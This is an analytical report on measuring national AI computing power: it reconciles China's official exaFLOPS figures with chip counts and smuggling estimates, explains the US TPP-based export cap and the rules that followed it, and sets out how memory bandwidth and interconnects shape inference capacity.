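The 2030 target is modest compared with recent growth. Going from 2,185 to 9,800 exaFLOPS in four and a half years takes growth of about 40% a year, whereas the total grew by 177% in the year to June 2026. At the second quarter's pace, China would reach the target around the end of 2028. The target is equivalent to 9.9 million H100s, about half of all the AI computing power that chip companies had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. If officials switched to 8-bit numbers before 2030, as they earlier switched from 32-bit to 16-bit, China could reach the target with about half the hardware.

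### Why the end of 2024 has two figures, 90 and 725

China Daily's *China charging ahead in computing power* (2025) cites the ministry for a total of 280 exaFLOPS at the end of 2024, of which 90 was intelligent computing power. For the same year, Gu reports an estimate by IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur of 725.3 exaFLOPS of intelligent computing power, about eight times the ministry's 90.

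Different number formats could explain only part of the gap. The ministry's 280 exaFLOPS continues a series that stood at 230 a year earlier, measured at 32-bit precision, while IDC's estimate is for 16-bit. By the usual rule that halving the bits doubles the rate, 90 exaFLOPS at 32-bit would become 180 at 16-bit, which would still leave a fourfold gap.

That rule fails between 32 and 16 bits for AI chips such as the H100. The effect can be calculated for the main Nvidia chips that China bought legally. The quantities below come from *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a 2026 article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology. The rates are Nvidia's peaks without sparsity.

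| | Chips | 16-bit TFLOP/s per chip | Ordinary 32-bit TFLOP/s per chip | Total at 16 bits, exaFLOPS | Total at 32 bits, exaFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 and A800 | 319,000 | 312 | 19.5 | 99.5 | 6.2 |
| H800 | 116,000 | 989 | 67 | 115.1 | 7.8 |
| H20 | 1,495,000 | 148 | 44 | 221.3 | 65.8 |
| Total | 1,931,000 | | | 435.9 | 79.8 |

The same chips have 5.5 times as much computing power in the 16-bit column as in the 32-bit column. If the ministry used ordinary 32-bit rates, the number format would explain most of the eightfold gap, and a roughly 1.5-fold difference in coverage would explain the rest. If it halved the 16-bit rates, as CAICT probably does, the format would explain only a factor of two, and the ministry would have missed about three-quarters of the capacity.

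The first explanation is more likely. It also accounts for the 2023 gap between the ministry and CAICT without assuming that the ministry missed most of the country's AI servers. But the Nvidia chips in the table total nearly 80 exaFLOPS at 32 bits. Even excluding the H20s that arrived in early 2025, that leaves little of the ministry's 90 exaFLOPS for Huawei's chips, so the ministry's coverage was probably incomplete too. Outsiders can't calculate exactly how much of the gap each explanation accounts for without the ministry's conversion rule.

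Joining the two series produces implausible growth rates. Capacity would have grown almost ninefold in six months, from the ministry's 90 exaFLOPS at the end of 2024 to its 788 in June 2025. If the starting figure were IDC's 725 instead, capacity would have grown by 9% in the first half of 2025 and then doubled in the second.

The ministry's plan called for more than 300 exaFLOPS in total by 2025, with 35% of it, or about 105 exaFLOPS, for intelligent (AI) computing. That AI target dates from the time of the 32-bit series, so it isn't directly comparable with the 788 exaFLOPS of June 2025, which is seven and a half times as large.

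Regional figures may have the same problem. CAICT puts the eight national computing hubs at 215.5 exaFLOPS in early 2025. Intelligent (AI) computing made up 80.8% of that, or 174 exaFLOPS, which would be 22% of the national figure for June 2025. 0dev reports that the hubs and three smaller zones had over 85% of the national total in July 2026. Construction could hardly have raised their capacity twelvefold in 16 months, so the two figures almost certainly use different number formats or boundaries.

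### ChinaTalk's chip-by-chip count

ChinaTalk analyst Aqib Zakaria tried to answer the question without official totals. Zakaria added up the chips that Chinese companies had bought, smuggled, made or rented by about the end of 2025, and converted them to H100e using their 8-bit rates.

| | Estimate, H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
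| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is about 14% of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide. Without the rented chips, China's share is about 9%, close to the 10% in Epoch AI's customs-based explorer. These two shares are not independent, because ChinaTalk takes its numbers for Nvidia and Huawei chips from Epoch AI.

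ChinaTalk has the most confidence in the legal purchases, since the sellers are public companies that report their revenue.

Huawei's chips provide 77% of the computing power in the domestic row, with about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 of the stronger 910Cs. T-Head, Alibaba's chip company, is next with an estimated 470,000 chips, but these add only 70,500 H100e because each has about 15% of an H100's computing power. Eight other makers, including Baidu's Kunlunxin and Cambricon, together contribute about 133,000 H100e. The conversion rates are uncertain for all of these chips, and ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese chips always perform as well as their data sheets state.

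The count also seems to leave out many small accelerators. According to IDC figures cited by CAICT, more than 2.7 million accelerators were sold in China in 2024, including about 820,000 from domestic makers. That leaves nearly 1.9 million foreign cards in one year, while ChinaTalk counts fewer than two million legal foreign chips for the whole period since 2020. The missing cards are probably weak ones for running small models, so including them would raise the number of chips much more than the computing power.

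ChinaTalk's range for the total is wider than it should be. It almost exactly matches the sum of the four lower limits, 1.75 million, and the sum of the four upper limits, 4.8 million. Adding the limits this way is correct only if all four estimates err in the same direction. If the errors were independent, the 90% range would be roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million.

ChinaTalk commissioned a second estimate, based on demand. Nick Corvino calculated how much computing power China would need to train and serve its AI models, and he and Zakaria did not compare notes until both had finished. He also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. The agreement makes a tenfold error less likely, but such a close match is partly luck, since ChinaTalk expects either figure to be right only within an order of magnitude. A demand-based estimate also depends on how busy the chips are. If the demand figure is right but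 half of China's chips are idle, the supply must be twice as large.

### Estimates of smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher estimate of smuggled chips than ChinaTalk does. Both estimates start from work by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist covering 2024.

| H100e | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 140,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025 | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| Total | 452,000 | 663,000 |
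| 90% range for the total | 194,000–1.3 million | 294,000–1.6 million |

(Epoch AI's yearly figures do not add up to its total because they are medians of separate distributions.)

Epoch AI estimates 30% more chips for 2025 than ChinaTalk does but 54% more computing power, because it assumes that about half of the chips were Blackwells. ChinaTalk's figure for 2024 is probably a little high because it counts all 140,000 chips as H100s. Epoch AI calculates that the original 2024 estimate comes to about 103,000 H100e, since a third of the chips were older A100s.

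Publicly alleged smuggling cases add up to nearly 300,000 H100e. Epoch AI's range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling becomes public, and Epoch considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. ChinaTalk's estimate also depends heavily on which cases are known. One criminal case, announced while Zakaria was working on the article, raised his median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

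Replacing ChinaTalk's figure with Epoch AI's would raise the total hardware inside China from 1.8 million to 2.0 million H100e, and a third of it would be smuggled. At the upper end of Epoch AI's range, smuggled chips would be the majority.

Reports from November 2026 conflict on whether Epoch AI's estimate of chip smuggling into China is too low or too high. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) cites two unnamed people who allege that one network moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. If true, that would be about half of the 466,000 that Epoch AI estimated for all smuggling through 2025, which would suggest that the estimate is too low.

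The total for alleged cases could be too high because of Megaspeed, which imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware into Southeast Asia. In a late 2025 audit, Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips, which Epoch AI's list of alleged cases counts as about 111,000 H100e. Nvidia has since said that it identified "substantially" all of them. If so, the alleged cases would total only about 170,000 H100e. Grunewald notes that Nvidia has not said how many it found, and that two of the eight data-centre operators it named told reporters they did not have the servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

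Legal imports have added little since. Grunewald estimates only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since the United States allowed their sale in December 2025. An H200 has the same peak rate as an H100, so the imported chips add about 2% to ChinaTalk's figure for hardware inside China.

### Capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad

The largest item in ChinaTalk's count, the computing capacity Chinese firms use abroad, is also the least certain. Zakaria started with foreign data centres reportedly linked to Chinese customers. The biggest unknown is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that serves ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. He added ranges for Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in Southeast Asia and for rentals in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, then multiplied by a factor to account for unreported rentals. He asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their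 capacity serves Chinese firms, but none would tell him.

These chips belong in a measure of accessible capacity but not in a measure of located or owned capacity. Subtracting China's 2.8 million from the world total therefore does not give the total for the rest of the world.

Whether chips rented abroad are as useful as chips at home is open to dispute. According to ChinaTalk, delays over long distances probably rule out large training runs. A reader commented that Chinese restrictions on sending data abroad are likely the bigger obstacle. The objection is a good one because the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with one another, and those in a Johor cluster can do that just as fast for a customer in Beijing as for one nearby.

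By ChinaTalk's figures, smuggled and rented chips together make up 52% of the computing power available to China. Grunewald put their share at almost half in November 2026. The difference is well within the error of either estimate, though it could mean that domestic production has grown faster than the other sources.

### Checking the official total against the chips

The official total for the end of 2025 was 1,590 exaFLOPS. At the H100's 16-bit rate, that equals:

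1,590 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (989 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.6 million H100s

ChinaTalk estimates that the hardware inside China, excluding the rentals, amounts to 1.8 million H100e. The official figure is 11% lower. That is a small difference, given that the official figure comes from Chinese data centres' reports to their government and ChinaTalk's estimate is based mostly on sales records and investigations outside the government.

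The units differ slightly because ChinaTalk's conversion uses 8-bit rates. This makes no difference for Nvidia's A100, H800, H20 and B200, which, like the H100, run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. A Chinese chip that speeds up by less than that would count for more in the official total than in ChinaTalk's.

The comparison is good evidence that the official series uses 16-bit numbers. If the 1,590 exaFLOPS were ordinary 32-bit performance, China would need the equivalent of 24 million H100s, more than the industry had sold worldwide. If it were 8-bit performance, China would need only 0.8 million, which is less than half of ChinaTalk's count and below its range.

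The official figure is about what the known supply of chips would produce. This match is also evidence against the vast hidden stock of AI chips in China that the press inferred from comparing the ministry's total with the TOP500.

The match between the official figure and the independent count does not show how many chips were smuggled. Legal purchases and domestic chips alone come to 1.36 million H100e. The official figure is 18% above that and 21% below the total that includes Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips. Both differences are smaller than the uncertainty about Huawei's output and the time it takes to install chips. It is also unclear whether operators report smuggled chips to the ministry.

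The two measures agree less closely on growth than on level. Between June and December 2025, the official total rose by 802 exaFLOPS, equal to about 810,000 H100s. Nvidia had almost stopped selling to China by then. For all of 2025, the higher estimate of Huawei's production is 555,000 H100e, and ChinaTalk's estimate of smuggling is 312,000. The official total therefore grew in six months by nearly as much as the combined estimate for those two sources over the full year.

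Some of the growth could be H20s and other chips that companies bought earlier and switched on late. The ministry may also have registered existing data centres it had previously missed. In either case, the official total was rising faster than the supply of chips. In June 2025 it stood at only 0.8 million H100s, well below what Chinese companies had probably acquired by then. A total that starts below the chip count and rises faster will match it at some date, even if neither is right. The agreement in December therefore supports the rough size of the total but is weak evidence of how fast China is adding capacity.

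### Idle chips and separate clusters

Both figures measure peak performance, not how much work the chips do. CAICT surveyed Chinese operators and found that training programs generally reach a low share of the peak, and that 40% to 50% is considered fairly good. At that rate, the June 2026 total of 2,185 exaFLOPS would deliver about 870 to 1,090 exaFLOPS if every chip were busy all the time.

Many of the chips in China's official total are not kept busy. CAICT says operators use their AI data centres to very different degrees, and it singles out those built by local governments and state-owned companies. It gives no national average. A centre in Ningbo reports more than 80% use, but CAICT presents it as a success, so it is unlikely to be typical. If chips were busy 60% of the time and reached 45% of their peak while working, they would deliver 27% of the official total.

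China also cannot use all of its capacity on one model. According to CAICT, training a large model from scratch takes a cluster of around 10,000 chips, while a small centre with a few hundred petaFLOPS can adapt an existing model or run a finished one. GMT8 Press reports 42 clusters of 10,000 or more chips at the end of 2025. Together they must have had at least 420,000 chips, or about 9% of the roughly 4.8 million that ChinaTalk's figures imply for the country. The true share is higher because some clusters are much larger than the minimum.

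Chinese telecom companies are trying to link separate centres. CAICT reports that China Unicom trained a model across sites 300 kilometres apart at over 95% of the effective speed of a single cluster. China Mobile and its partners reached 98% in a test with a model of 70 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of the leading laboratories. If such links work as well for the largest models, the national total will become a better guide to what China can train.

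## The US rule that capped countries' chip imports by processing performance

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule. The rule used a hardware measure to limit how much AI computing power most other countries could import.

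Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and that BIS would not enforce it, according to the law firm Steptoe's briefing *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. The cap therefore never stopped a sale, but it is still worth studying because few governments have tried to set a national quantity of computing power in law.

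### How total processing performance works

The rule measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which US export controls already used to decide which chips need a licence:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the number format

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which counts as two operations on data sheets, so 2 × MacTOPS is the peak rate in TFLOP/s. BIS uses the dense rate, without sparsity. If a chip supports several formats, its TPP is the highest result among them.

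| H100 format | Peak, TFLOP/s | Bit length | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit, on matrix units | 67 | 64 | 4,288 |
| Ordinary 32-bit | 67 | 32 | 2,144 |
| 16-bit | 989 | 16 | 15,824 |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 |

The H100's TPP is therefore about 15,800, whether the calculation uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers.

Reporting national totals in TPP would avoid much of the confusion over number formats. China's official 1,590 exaFLOPS at the end of 2025, at 16 bits, is about 25 billion TPP. If the ministry switched to 8-bit numbers, its exaFLOPS figure could roughly double while the TPP stayed the same. The TPP total is also the same whether a B200 counts as one GPU or two, since each of its two dies has 20,000 TPP and the whole package has 40,000.

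The weighting works less well for chips that gain more than usual from shorter numbers. Nvidia's figures for its Rubin data centre imply a TPP per chip of 64,000 at 16 bits, 140,000 at 8 bits and 200,000 at 4 bits. This threefold range is still much narrower than the twelvefold range in exaFLOPS. The rule takes the highest value, so a developer training in 16-bit numbers would get far less out of a Rubin than its TPP suggests.

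TPP can also overstate a chip's performance. A chip that matches the H100 at 16 bits but has no 8-bit mode gets the same TPP, even though it is half as fast for a developer who uses 8-bit numbers.

Like other peak figures, TPP leaves out software, memory and the links between chips. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100 but more and faster memory. An H800 also has the same TPP, but its links to other chips are slower, which matters when thousands of chips train one model. Two chips with equal TPP can also perform very differently if developers have good software for only one of them.

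### The three groups of countries

The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, then treated three groups of countries differently:

- The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, had no national cap. Companies based there could generally buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions.
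- For countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and for Macau, BIS would presume that it should refuse a licence.
- Every other country had a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. BIS would normally approve licences up to the cap and refuse them beyond it.

The large middle group included India, Brazil, Switzerland and Poland. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were on the list of allies.

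In H100s, the cap comes to:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 chips

The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet on the rule, rounded this to 50,000 "advanced GPUs". A government that gave the US security assurances could get up to twice that number.

BIS called the cap a "cumulative maximum installed base", although it excluded chips exported before 2025. BIS planned to total the TPP on the licences it granted from 2025 onwards, using the purchase orders that exporters had to submit, and subtract the TPP of chips that had failed, left the country or gone to another buyer. It also promised to publish each country's progress towards its cap, which would have provided a rare, though partial, official data series on AI chip imports.

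### What the cap would have allowed

The same cap allows very different numbers of chips depending on the model:

| Chip | TPP | Chips within 790 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 334,000, but exempt |
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 158,000 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 49,900 |
| Nvidia B200 | 40,000 | 19,750 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 200,000 | 3,950 |

(The Rubin row assumes that Nvidia's 4-bit figure is a dense rate.)

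The cap covered only chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or of at least 1,600 if they also had a "performance density" of at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. The H20 has a TPP below 4,800 and a large die of about 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of only 2.9, so it would not have counted towards the cap. A country could have imported a million H20s, with three times as much TPP as the cap, without using any of its allowance.

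For chips above the threshold, a cap on total processing performance (TPP) has a clear advantage over a cap on the number of chips, because faster chips use up more of the allowance. At Epoch AI's prices, about $730 million worth of B200s would have reached the cap.

Because the cap was fixed, its share of the world's AI computing power shrinks as the total grows. The cap equaled about 0.7% of all the AI computing power sold worldwide by the end of 2024. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, it would equal about 0.04% by the end of 2027. One of the EU's planned gigafactories, with 100,000 B200s, would have needed five times the national cap if a member state such as Poland had hosted it.

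### What did not count towards the cap

Under an exemption for small orders, each buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. BIS counted only licensed chips towards a country's cap, so these orders used none of it. Ten organisations that each bought the maximum in all three years would have imported 807 million TPP, more than the cap. To limit abuse, BIS made subsidiaries share their parent company's allowance and barred buyers from using the exemption through distributors.

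The largest exceptions were for approved data-centre companies. A company could apply to become a "national validated end user" in a particular country, subject to security checks. If approved, it had its own allowance there, which rose from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5,064 million in 2027, or from about 40,000 H100s to 320,000. These chips did not count towards the country's cap, and several approved companies could operate in the same country. Three of them could together have had 960,000 H100s by 2027, about 19 times the national cap.

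American and allied companies could apply for a universal authorisation to build data centres in many countries. BIS limited these companies by the share of their own computing power that they placed abroad:

- at most 25% outside the United States and its 18 listed allies;
- at most 7% in any one country outside that group;
- for American companies, at most 50% outside the United States.

These limits rose with the amount of computing capacity a company owned. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025. Seven per cent of that is 350,000 H100e, so Google alone could have placed about seven times the national cap in a country such as India. The rule was therefore much stricter on the capacity that local companies owned than on the capacity located in the country.

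The rule exempted chips imported for manufacturing, so chips sent to a factory in Mexico for assembly into servers did not count towards Mexico's cap. The exporter had to record how many entered the factory and how many left. Such chips can also inflate a country's import total in customs records, since they may leave the country after assembly.

Adding up the licences would therefore have greatly understated the capacity in some countries. The rule required approved companies to report the number and type of their chips at each site twice a year, which would have given BIS better data, but it did not commit BIS to publishing those reports.

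### Objections and replies

The cap took no account of a country's size. India and Switzerland had the same allowance, which came to about 34 H100s per million people in India and 5,500 in Switzerland. BIS could argue that it was trying to limit security risks rather than distribute chips fairly, and that larger countries could get more through approved companies. But the bureau did not explain how it chose the 790 million figure. It explained only the company allowances, which it set about a year behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need.

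Steptoe reports that the Trump administration objected that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. The Biden White House had argued that the cap left enough computing power for foreign governments, healthcare providers and local businesses. Both could be right, since 50,000 H100s are plenty for a national health service but not for a company that wants to compete with the largest cloud providers.

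BIS argued mainly that chips sold to third countries could end up in China, and pointed to reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. Later estimates of smuggling support this concern. A cap would also have made very large purchases harder to hide. If Megaspeed had spent its $4.6 billion on B200s at Epoch AI's price, their total TPP would have been over six times one country's cap. But licences and inspections might have caught the same purchases without a cap, and a smuggler could have spread smaller orders over several countries.

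A national total was also a poor way to prevent the training of advanced models. BIS wrote that the cap would let countries develop "any AI models short of the frontier". The same rule set 10²⁶ training operations as the point at which a model needed special controls. A country that put 49,900 H100s in one cluster, running at 40% of their 16-bit peak, would reach that point in about 59 days. If the same chips were spread over fifty unconnected sites, each site would take about eight years. Both cases counted the same toward the cap, although BIS could attach conditions to individual licences.

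### The rules in force in late 2026

The cap's wording remained after the decision not to enforce it. CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces US trade regulations, still had instructions for exports to countries with a "per-country TPP allocation" when its text was checked on 26 August 2026. Other controls still applied. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes May 2026 guidance confirming that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents, even if those companies operate elsewhere.

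US export controls still use TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) allows case-by-case decisions on exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000. The H200 and AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900, fall below this threshold, but the B200 does not. The rule also limits how fast a chip can exchange data with its memory, which TPP does not measure.

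That rule also contains the closest thing to a national cap now in force. For each chip model, the total TPP exported to China and Macau may not exceed half of the total shipped to customers in the United States. Chips of the same model have the same TPP, so this effectively limits the number of chips. If American customers had received a million H200s, China could get up to 500,000, with ten times as much TPP as the 2025 rule allowed India. BIS can still refuse any licence, and actual imports have been far smaller.

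For the United Arab Emirates, the US government lists the buyers that may receive certain advanced chips without a licence, instead of setting a total for the country. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* reproduces the list.

The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and deals with computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule aims to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.

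Under the main changes listed in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. They also need one for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is a qualifying company with American headquarters.

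TPP still helps define which chips are advanced enough for these controls, but Morrison Foerster's list includes no national allowance. The licence requirement for data centres depends on who uses the computing power, so it applies to accessible capacity, which the 2025 cap did not measure. Exporters must report licence-free shipments to American companies in the five countries, which will give BIS a partial record of the chips there.

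## Measuring inference capacity by memory and communication as well as FLOP/s

H100 equivalents, exaFLOPS and TPP all measure peak arithmetic performance. But a lot of AI hardware does inference, running a trained model to answer users. During inference, a chip's arithmetic units often sit idle until data arrives from memory or other chips. Two countries with the same total FLOP/s can therefore serve very different numbers of users.

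### Why memory limits the speed of an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first phase of inference, called prefill, the chip processes all the prompt's tokens together. Each time it fetches part of the model from memory, it can use that part in thousands of calculations, so the chip's arithmetic speed usually limits how fast prefill runs.

In the second phase, called decoding, the model generates its answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the one before, so the chip has to read the model from memory again for every token, and does little arithmetic each time. The speed depends mostly on memory bandwidth, the amount of data the memory can deliver per second.

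Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives a formula for decoding on a single chip with short prompts. The time per token is the larger of two quantities:

fetch time = model size ÷ memory bandwidth

arithmetic time = 2 × number of parameters × number of users ÷ peak FLOP/s

Parameters are the numbers in a model that are set during training. A chip can fetch parameters and calculate at the same time, so the slower of the two determines the total time. All the users share one fetch, so adding users takes no extra time until the arithmetic takes longer than the fetch.

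### The H20 against the H100

The table assumes a model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each, or 70 gigabytes. The H100 figures come from SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*. Analysts commonly cite the figures used here for the H20, Nvidia's slowed-down chip for China. The last three rows follow from Erdil's formula.

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit peak, TFLOP/s | 1,979 | 296 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 3.35 | 4.0 |
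| Memory, gigabytes | 80 | 96 |
| Fetch time, milliseconds | 20.9 | 17.5 |
| Arithmetic time for one user, milliseconds | 0.07 | 0.47 |
| Tokens per second for one user | 48 | 57 |

The H20 has 15% of the H100's FLOP/s but generates an answer for a single user 19% faster, because both chips spend nearly all of that time reading data from memory, which the H20 does faster.

The H100 regains its lead when many people use the chip at once:

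| Users at once | H100, total tokens per second | H20, total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 57 |
| 32 | 1,530 | 1,830 |
| 44 | 2,110 | 2,110 |
| 100 | 4,790 | 2,110 |
| 300 | 14,100 | 2,110 |

The H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at 37 users, while the H100 can serve about 295 before additional users slow it down.

Long prompts also favour the H100. The next table gives the time for one user to get a 1,000-token answer. It leaves out the arithmetic that relates each token to the earlier ones, which would slow the H20 more than the H100.

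| Prompt | H100, seconds | H20, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 21.5 | 21.3 |
| 128,000 tokens | 30.0 | 78.0 |
| 128,000 tokens, 95% already processed | 21.3 | 20.5 |

The last row is typical of AI agents, which resend the growing conversation to the model at every step. The chip can keep its earlier results in a store called the KV cache and process only what is new. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report in *AgentX* that more than 95% of the prompt comes from this cache in the coding sessions they recorded.

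However, the cache takes up memory. An 8,000-token conversation needs about 0.28 gigabytes with a cache as compact as that of Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model. After loading the 70-gigabyte model, a single H100 has room for about 35 such conversations and an H20 for about 92. The H100 would therefore run out of memory before reaching 44 users, the point at which it overtakes the H20. Operators avoid this limit by spreading the model over several chips.

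These differences are large enough to change national comparisons. A country with 669,000 H20s has the same peak 8-bit FLOP/s as one with 100,000 H100s, but eight times the memory bandwidth, at about three times the cost. The 1.5 million H20s that Nvidia sold count as 224,000 H100e but have as much memory bandwidth as 1.8 million H100s.

The H200 counts the same as the H100 in H100e and TPP, but it is better at inference because its memory is newer and has six stacks instead of five, according to IFP, a Washington think tank.

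### Links between chips

Chips that share a model have to exchange partial results several times in every layer of the network, which takes time. Erdil adds this to the formula:

time per token = layers × exchanges per layer × time per exchange + (fetch or arithmetic time ÷ number of chips)

The time per exchange grows with the number of chips, N. Erdil approximates it as 2 microseconds × (√N − 1), which is close to the best that current hardware can do. If the 70-gigabyte model has 80 layers and four exchanges in each, a single user gets these speeds from H100s:

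| Chips | Exchanges, milliseconds | Fetching, milliseconds | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20.9 | 48 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 264 |
| 16 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 310 |
| 72 | 4.8 | 0.3 | 197 |

Beyond about 16 chips, adding more makes each answer slower. Even the figure for 16 is optimistic, because Nvidia's fast links join H100s only in groups of eight, and chips in different groups have to communicate over a slower network.

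Larger groups of chips are much more useful for very large models. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters and takes up about 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. Eight H100s have a total of 640 gigabytes of memory, which leaves 17.5 gigabytes per chip for users' conversations. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 rack, with 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, has 20,700 gigabytes, which leaves about 280 gigabytes per chip. Each GPU in the rack can therefore hold about 16 times as many conversations as an H100, though its 8-bit arithmetic is only 2.5 times as fast.

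### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, November 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. The index estimates how much inference each chip can do on a fixed workload, in units of one GB300 GPU in a 72-GPU rack.

According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), Li distinguishes three quantities:

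- concurrency, the number of requests per chip at one time;
- output speed, the tokens per second that each request receives;
- throughput, the tokens per second that each chip produces.

An operator can raise throughput by serving more requests at once, but each user then waits longer. A score therefore has to assume a minimum response speed, as well as a model and a typical prompt.

The table converts two of the results that Nexithon Technologies gives for agent work. An asterisk marks a derived figure.

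| | Index, GB300 = 1* | Inference capacity, H100 = 1 | 8-bit FLOP/s, H100 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 0.04 | 1 | 1 |
| B300 in an eight-GPU server | 0.53 | 13* | about 2.5 |
| GB300 in a 72-GPU rack | 1 | 25 | 2.5 |

The B300 and the GB300 use the same silicon, so the 1.9-fold difference between them comes mainly from the links. The GB300 has room for 16 times as many conversations as the H100, which probably explains much of its lead, although a chip also has to fetch more data and do more arithmetic to serve all of those extra users.

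By these scores, a country with 250,000 H100s and one with 100,000 GB300s have the same H100e total, but the second has ten times the capacity for agent work.

An earlier model from Epoch AI shows how this kind of estimate works. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), published in May, compares the total arithmetic time with the total fetch time for a batch of requests and takes the longer one. For a GB200 rack, the generation before the GB300, serving Kimi K2.6 with 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers, the time for a batch of B requests is roughly:

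time in milliseconds = the larger of 1.5 × B and 869 + 0.5 × B

In batches of up to about 869 requests, fetching data from memory takes longer than the arithmetic, so each extra request adds little time. In larger batches, the arithmetic takes longer, and adding requests only makes everyone wait longer. With 25,000-token prompts, the batch limit falls to 130 requests.

The researchers then adjusted the model to fit 111 measured runs. The chips reached about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed but only 30% of their peak memory bandwidth, and each token took an extra 5 milliseconds. The 30% also reflects time lost to communication. These corrections cut the estimate for a GB200 rack from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens per second. If the two percentages also held for the H20 and the H100, the H20 would keep its lead up to about 96 users instead of 44.

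### Why inference capacity grew 4.6-fold and FLOP/s 2.6-fold

Li combined the Index with Epoch AI's chip sales data in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Li found that the world's capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

If each chip model has a fixed score, the extra growth can only come from a change in which chips companies own. GB300s have ten times as much inference capacity per unit of 8-bit arithmetic as H100s, so capacity rises faster than FLOP/s as they make up more of the total. An invented stock of chips shows the effect:

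| | Start | One year later | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s | 600,000 | 600,000 | |
| GB300s | 160,000 | 800,000 | |
| H100e | 1.0 million | 2.6 million | 2.6× |
| Inference capacity, GB300 equivalents | 184,000 | 824,000 | 4.5× |

The real stock also includes TPUs and many other chips, but this kind of shift is enough to produce a gap like Li's. The gap should narrow once most of the world's chips are in large racks, unless Rubin and later generations bring another jump of the same size.

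Epoch AI's May model produced a lower growth estimate of about 3.4-fold a year for both short and long prompts. This matched the growth in computing power, even though total memory bandwidth was growing 4.1-fold. The model assumed every GPU was in a 72-GPU rack, so it could not account for a shift from small servers to large racks. The difference between the estimates is a good reason to treat the 4.6-fold figure as specific to one workload and one method.

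### Checking the scores against measured speeds

The best public source of measured speeds is InferenceX, an open benchmark from SemiAnalysis. *About InferenceX* explains that the benchmark runs open models on real hardware, publishes the scripts and logs, and repeats a test whenever the software or another part of the setup changes. The older tests use prompts and answers of fixed length. A newer one, AgentX, replays recorded coding sessions with synthetic text but real lengths and timing. It includes the pauses, the growing conversations and the extra agents that a main agent starts.

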